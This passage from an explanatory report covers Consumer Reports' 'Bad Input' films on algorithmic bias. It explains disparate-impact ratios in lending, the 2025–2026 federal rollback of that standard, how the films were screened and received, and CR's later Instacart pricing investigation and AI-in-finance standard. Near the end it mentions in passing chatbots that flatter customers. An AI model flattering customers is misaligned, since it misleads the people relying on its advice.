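The lender approves 60 of 100 Black applicants and 80 of 100 white applicants, a ratio of 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but lending law has no such fixed threshold. With 100 people in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. With ten in each, 6 approvals against 8 would give the same ratio but could easily be due to chance. The disparity sounds worse when measured by refusals, because the lender refuses Black applicants twice as often as white applicants (40 against 20).

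The ratio can't explain the gap. Imagine that the lender approves 90% of people with strong credit and 40% of people with weak credit, whatever their race. If 80 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black applicants have strong credit, the approvals come to:

White: (80 × 0.9) + (20 × 0.4) = 80

Black: (40 × 0.9) + (60 × 0.4) = 60

This lender treats people with the same credit identically, but a prejudiced lender who turned away 20 well-qualified Black applicants could produce the same totals, so a disparate-impact case involves more than the ratio. The lender can reply that its rule serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default, and the other side can then try to show that a different rule would meet that need with less harm.

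Asking, as Saleh does, whether an algorithm could be fairer amounts to looking for that other rule before anybody sues. Developers build many models from the same data, changing which factors go in and how much each one counts. They test each model on loans that weren't used to build it and record how well it predicts default and its approval ratio. Then they drop the models that predict clearly worse than the current one and choose the fairest of the rest. This can work because two models may be almost equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people.

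Suppose 5% of the loans that the lender makes with its current model default. If an alternative model approves 79 white and 67 Black applicants and 5.1% of its loans default, the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.85, with one extra default per thousand loans. Many lenders would probably accept that, but the choice gets harder as the number of extra defaults grows, and defaults also hurt borrowers, who can lose their homes. A search through hundreds of models will also turn up some that look fairer by luck, so the lender has to check the chosen model on fresh data. Saleh's second look can use the same method on a smaller scale, with another model rechecking the applicants whom the first one rejected.

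### US lending law since 2023

When the film came out, federal agencies were pushing lenders in this direction. In April 2023 four of them warned that technology marketed as a way to remove bias could still "produce outcomes that result in unlawful discrimination", Inman reported. A year earlier the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had told lenders that using complex technology didn't excuse them from explaining a refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A reason such as "too much debt" may help an applicant correct an error, but it can't reveal a pattern across many applicants.

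Disparate impact was the main legal tool for acting on such patterns, and the Trump administration has largely abandoned it. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to remove it from their rules and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026). A year later the CFPB removed the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from Regulation B, which had contained it since 1977. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the bureau received opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It took effect on 21 July 2026. Lenders must still explain refusals because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires it.

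The new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. Rouzer (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the ban had stopped lenders from avoiding Black neighborhoods when placing branches and advertising, the oldest way that location affects who gets a loan. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact in August.

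The CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). That approach might catch a loan officer who writes something racist in an email, but it is poorly suited to software, which can produce a large gap between groups even if no one at the company intended it.

Opponents of disparate-impact rules argue that fear of a bad ratio pushes lenders into considering race, which the law forbids. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes this argument in a lawsuit against New Jersey's rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The argument has some force when a lender changes individual decisions to improve its figures. It is weaker when developers search for a fairer model, because although they use race to compare candidate models, the one they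 choose applies the same race-blind factors to everyone. A court might still object to using race in the comparison.

Other states besides New Jersey are keeping the standard. In September, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued to overturn the CFPB's rule, the second such suit according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB can't undo that ruling by changing its regulation, so private lawsuits over biased mortgage software remain possible, though they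 are slow and expensive.

It is hard to predict how much borrowers will lose from the federal retreat. Bhutta and colleagues think stricter enforcement would have done little to shrink the gap in refusals, because most of the gap comes from differences in applicants' finances. But they credit the progress since the 1990s to lenders' better compliance with fair lending laws, and warn that open discrimination could become more common again if enforcement relaxed.

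## How the films were spread and received, and their place in Consumer Reports' work

Consumer Reports put the three films on their own website, where visitors could also sign a petition, download conversation prompts and find organizations working on the same problems. In late May 2023, it encouraged people to screen the films in their communities.

### The petition and the screenings

In the petition, Consumer Reports asks companies to "have processes in place to avoid biases" and to "conduct public audits and reviews of their existing algorithms". It gives loans, car insurance and medical services as examples, but names no company, sets no deadline and doesn't specify who should do the audits or what they should test. It's also unclear whether "public" means companies should publish the results. A company could run a quick internal check, announce it and fairly claim to have met the request.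 In the launch release, Michael Akinwumi made a stricter request, calling for independent audits.

Audits also suit some of the films' subjects better than others. An auditor could measure an oximeter's error on dark skin or compare a lender's refusals by race, but couldn't settle whether a company should run face searches on its customers at all.

The Kapor Center hosted a free screening at the New Parkway Theater in Oakland on 16 May. Its event page lists 35 minutes for the films, 30 for a panel and ten for audience questions. The panelists were Akinwumi, Brian Vines of CR and Khari Johnson, who covered AI for WIRED. Lili Gangas of Kapor moderated.

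The New York screening, on 31 May, was part of a monthly series of networking evenings that usually draw about 200 people, according to Tech Jobs for Good's *Responsible Tech Mixer + Celebration for BAD INPUT* (2023). All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit for people who work on technology's social effects, organized it. Betaworks, the venue, listed Gangas, Crystal Grant and Nabiha Syed as panelists, with Vines as moderator. Syed ran The Markup, which had published the 2021 analysis of mortgage refusals. All Tech Is Human's newsletter the following week, *Responsible Tech Guide working group*, reported that the nonprofit's founder had opened the evening with a plea to stop dwelling on an AI apocalypse and focus on real-world harms.

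Neither panel included a lender, an oximeter manufacturer or a facial recognition vendor, so the films' claims probably met little resistance. Many people in the New York audience probably already cared about the subject, since the event was for people in the field.

CR said it worked with its outreach partners to reach the people algorithmic bias was most likely to harm. The partners were the ACLU, Girls Who Code, Mozilla, All Tech Is Human, the Algorithmic Justice League, the National Fair Housing Alliance and The Markup. A fair housing group could plausibly help reach those people, but a technology mixer in Manhattan is less likely to.

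### What the audience figures measure

The audience figures come from Consumer Reports' own entry for the Shorty Impact Awards. The organization counted more than 15,000 petition signatures, more than 1,000 people at events, coverage by 40 television stations, 2.5 million views on social media and 26,000 visits to the films' website. The events included some with Mozilla and RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology, so the attendance figure covers more than the Oakland and New York screenings.

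Dividing visits by views gives:

26,000 ÷ 2,500,000 × 100 = 1.04 visits per 100 views

This isn't the share of viewers who clicked through to the website, because some visitors presumably came from television reports, emails or searches, and one person can account for several views or visits. Views are also a loose measure of attention, because social platforms often count a view after a few seconds and each film runs for more than five minutes. CR doesn't report how many people watched to the end.

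Dividing signatures by visits, which gives a remarkably high 58%, is even more misleading, because people can sign on the petition's own page without visiting the films' website or watching anything. CR could also have asked its members to sign. It had 6 million in 2024, according to Consumer Federation of America and Consumer Reports' *Urgent Call for Regulatory Clarity* (2024), a letter to a federal regulator. If one member in 400 signed, that would produce 15,000 signatures.

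CR wrote in the entry that the campaign "raised awareness of algorithmic bias", but none of these figures measures what anyone learned. CR could have measured that by questioning viewers before and after they watched, or by comparing them with similar people who hadn't seen the films. For its *AI in Financial Services* (2026), CR commissioned NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to survey 4,073 American adults in September and October 2025. Three-quarters were concerned that AI in financial services could discriminate by characteristics such as race or income, according to Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). Without a comparable survey from before the films, and a question about who had seen them, that result can't show whether *Bad Input* changed anyone's mind.

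The figures also don't measure whether companies changed their conduct. CR's entry names no company that agreed to an audit or changed an algorithm because of the petition.

### Press coverage and awards

The 40 television broadcasters included Telemundo's stations in Chicago and Phoenix and the community broadcaster BronxNet. CR's experts gave some live interviews, but at least part of the coverage was CR's own text. FOX6's *Can technology discriminate?* (2023), from Milwaukee, carries a Consumer Reports copyright notice, and KRGV's *CR investigates*, from Texas, is almost word for word the same. The reports by News4JAX in Jacksonville and NewsChannel 5's *Consumer Reports investigation shows technology's hidden biases* in Nashville share much of the wording and follow the same order.

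The Jacksonville and Nashville stations quote Vines as saying that the information used in redlining has largely gone into new algorithms, but the Milwaukee and Texas stations state this as fact, without attribution. This matters because the claim is the least well-supported in the coverage, since the systems that assess most mortgages can't use race or neighborhood.

All four reports also end with the same advice to post fewer pictures of yourself and your family, and to be careful about joining public Wi-Fi networks and entering personal information. This might reduce a person's exposure to facial recognition, but it can't make an oximeter more accurate or a mortgage decision fairer. The advice also leaves viewers to protect themselves, whereas CR's petition puts the responsibility on companies.

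Inman published a better article on launch day. Its reporter, Matt Carter, began with the possibility that AI could help lenders assess people without credit records, then turned to the risk of discrimination. He quoted the mortgage film at some length and connected it with recent warnings from federal agencies, though everyone he quoted about the film either appeared in it or worked for its funder. The Technically Human podcast spent 72 minutes on the subject that September, more than four times the films' combined length, but its guests, Gangas and CR's Amira Dhalla, had both worked on the project.

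Searches for the films by name return no independent reviews, published criticism or audience research. This is weak evidence about their quality, since critics seldom review five-minute campaign films, but it means the public record of their reception comes almost entirely from the people who made or promoted them.

The films were a finalist in the Video Series category of the 8th Annual Shorty Impact Awards, according to Consumer Reports' *CR named a Finalist for A Shorty Impact Award!* They also won silver in the Responsible Tech category of the 3rd Annual Anthem Awards, which honor work with a social purpose. CR had asked supporters to vote for the films in a separate Anthem contest, the Community Voice Award, according to Consumer Reports' *CR is Finalist for An Anthem Award*.

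### CR's other work on algorithms

CR was campaigning on algorithmic bias well before the films. In December 2020 it started a petition, Consumer Reports' *Congress* (2020), for congressional hearings on the subject. CR wanted lawmakers to ask executives how they tested AI and researchers how bias gets into it.

In October 2022, Consumer Reports published a paper by Nandita Sampath, an AI policy analyst, on the legal obstacles facing outsiders who audit algorithms. Consumer Reports (2022) argued that the government must ultimately set standards for testing, but that independent researchers can expose harms in the meantime. They often need to create test accounts or collect data automatically, and a website's terms of service may forbid both. CR proposed safe harbors that would protect auditors from legal liability in certain cases, according to its summary, *Opening Black Boxes*. The *Bad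 Input* petition, released seven months later, asked companies for audits but did not call for safe harbors.

After the films came out, CR encouraged the petition's signers to contact their senators in support of the *Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act* (2023). Senator Edward Markey introduced the bill on 13 July 2023 with Sheldon Whitehouse and Elizabeth Warren. It would have barred online platforms from using personal information in discriminatory ways and required them to be more open about their algorithms. It went to the Senate commerce committee that day and got no further, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. The House version stalled in a subcommittee, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. ProPublica's *Bills Similar to S.2325 in Other Congresses* shows that Markey's 2021 version also never got past the committee.

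The bill was an odd match for the films because it dealt with online platforms such as social media sites. It might have helped with discriminatory advertising for loans, but it would have done nothing about oximeters and probably little about police face searches or mortgage underwriting.

CR's next effort was much closer to the mortgage film, in which Kareem Saleh recommends searching for a fairer model. In the June 2024 letter, CR and the Consumer Federation of America asked the CFPB to state in writing that lenders must search for less discriminatory algorithms and use them. The bureau's staff had said publicly several times that they expected lenders to do this, but the bureau had issued no formal guidance.

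Consumer Federation of America and Consumer Reports argued that punishing lenders wasn't enough, because enforcement can begin only after somebody has been harmed. They had also heard that some lenders' employees wanted to look for fairer models, but colleagues who feared this would create legal risk stopped them. Clear guidance could settle such disagreements. The groups acknowledged objections that detailed rules might help lenders game the system or favor particular vendors, but said the CFPB could write flexible guidance that didn't prescribe one method.

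They based the duty on disparate impact. The CFPB removed that standard from its lending rule in July 2026, so the request lost its legal basis, at least under that rule.

In August 2025 CR set out its positions on automated decision-making technology, which is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a home. Consumer Reports' *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems* (2025) gives examples of bad systems, including a résumé screener that picked out playing high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the best predictors of success at work. CR supports laws that would:

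- require companies to test their systems for bias, accuracy and legal compliance before release and periodically afterward
- require them to give people useful information, before and after a decision, about how the software influences it
- let people correct and appeal important decisions
- let people sue companies that break the rules, or give state offices enough money to enforce them

Testing and appeals catch different mistakes. Another of CR's examples is software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It was supposed to find the sickest patients, but it predicted whose care would cost the most. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how much help Black patients needed. A patient who checked her own record might have found every figure correct and had nothing to appeal. Researchers could find the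 fault only by comparing many patients' scores with their actual health.

These positions go further than the 2023 petition because CR now wants the law to require testing that it had previously asked companies to do voluntarily. Colorado had already passed a law in 2024 with rights to an explanation, correction and appeal, and California's privacy agency had adopted similar rules for fewer uses. CR's August list still didn't call for an outside auditor, so companies could do the testing themselves.

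### The Instacart investigation

*Bad Input* presents other people's research, including Thomas Valley's work on oximeters, but in 2025 CR produced its own evidence. That May, Consumer Reports (2025) reported that the supermarket chain Kroger was using customers' data to estimate their incomes, and in September CR began testing prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery app.

CR worked with Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit media organization. *Same Cart, Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) describes five experiments with a total of 437 volunteers, who chose the same products from the same store at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. If one shopper saw eggs at $3.99 and another saw them at $4.79 (invented prices), neither would have noticed the gap alone, and it couldn't have come from a different branch or an overnight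 price change.

Some volunteers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did for identical items, according to *Instacart’s AI-enabled pricing experiments may be inflating your grocery bill* (WAFB, 2025). A CR reporter told the station that every volunteer had been part of a pricing experiment. The retailers included Costco, Kroger, Safeway and Target. The extra cost could reach $1,200 a year, according to *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows* (Lozo, 2025), though presumably only for a household that kept getting the higher prices.

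The price comparison showed that different shoppers got different prices, but not that one racial group paid more, so it isn't evidence of algorithmic bias in the films' sense. It also can't show why a particular person got a higher price. It does get around the main difficulty the films describe, which is that nobody can see a pattern from a single decision. The same test would be hard to run on mortgages, because applicants differ more than cartons of eggs do and volunteers would have to apply for real loans.

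CR published the findings on 9 December 2025 and started another petition. This time Consumer Reports (2025) named the company and asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate it. The same day, Senator Ruben Gallego announced a bill to stop companies from using personal data to set individual prices. The bill would not necessarily cover tests that assign prices at random. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the FTC within two weeks, and Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation in response to CR's work. The FTC wouldn't confirm this, but told CR it was "disturbed" by what it had read.

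On 22 December Instacart ended the tests. CBS News' *Instacart to end AI price tests for retailers following investigation* quotes a spokesperson as saying that retailers could no longer use its Eversight software to test item prices. Instacart credited customers' feedback rather than CR, but it acted 13 days after publication, and there is little doubt that the investigation prompted the decision. Instacart still lets retailers and brands test different promotions and discounts, so shoppers may not all pay the same. That month it also agreed to refund $60 million in an unrelated FTC case about delivery fees and subscriptions.

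New York's attorney general asked Instacart in a January 2026 letter whether it was complying with a state law on disclosing algorithmic prices. That October, the FTC was launching an investigation into surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set prices, while DoorDash planned to buy Instacart for about $17 billion, according to Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up*.

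No comparable chain of events followed *Bad Input*, and no available source credits the films with changing policy or a company's conduct. That doesn't prove that investigations work better than films. Higher grocery bills can anger almost anyone, and Instacart could turn off a price test within days, whereas an oximeter manufacturer might have to redesign its product.

### AI in finance

In 2026 Consumer Reports concentrated on AI in financial services. In the spring it published a survey of existing rules and gaps, and in June a paper on companies' duties to their customers. It divides these duties into five groups: accurate information, fair treatment, consumer control, accountability when something goes wrong, and responsibility for wider effects such as energy use and dependence on a few suppliers.

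The paper's section on fair treatment returns to the main concern of *Bad Input* with more specific demands. Consumer Reports (CR) wants companies to test high-risk financial systems for bias before using them, keep monitoring them, give independent auditors access, and compensate people harmed by biased decisions. It also wants lenders to test credit models for disparate impact and report the results to regulators. The timing was poor because, as CR noted in a post introducing the paper, *AI Has Become the Infrastructure of Finance*, federal enforcement of the main lending discrimination law was about to stop testing for unequal outcomes.

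Racial bias is now a smaller part of a broader CR program that also covers chatbots that flatter customers and AI agents that move money for them. In CR's 2025 survey, when people chose improvements they wanted in financial services, 49% picked better data security and 22% picked less bias. But only 18% were comfortable with AI approving or refusing mortgages, and 51% said independent audits would increase their trust in a company's AI.

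CR also published a Consumer Finance AI Standard in 2026, with nine principles and procedures for checking products against them. The eighth principle is that AI products "must not produce discriminatory outcomes, directly or indirectly", including through data that stand in for race. The plainer version on CR's website, *Consumer Finance AI Standard*, reads: "You are treated based on your actual financial situation, not who you are."

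The two versions could conflict. A lender that considered only people's finances would satisfy the plain version but could still refuse far more Black applicants than white ones, because of the wealth gap that redlining helped create. Whether that lender would pass depends on how an evaluator interprets "discriminatory outcomes". CR has invited companies and regulators to try the standard on real products. In August 2026 Delicia Hand, who leads CR's AI policy work, discussed its research in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI in Financial Services* (2026), a podcast from Ballard Spahr, a law firm that represents the financial industry.
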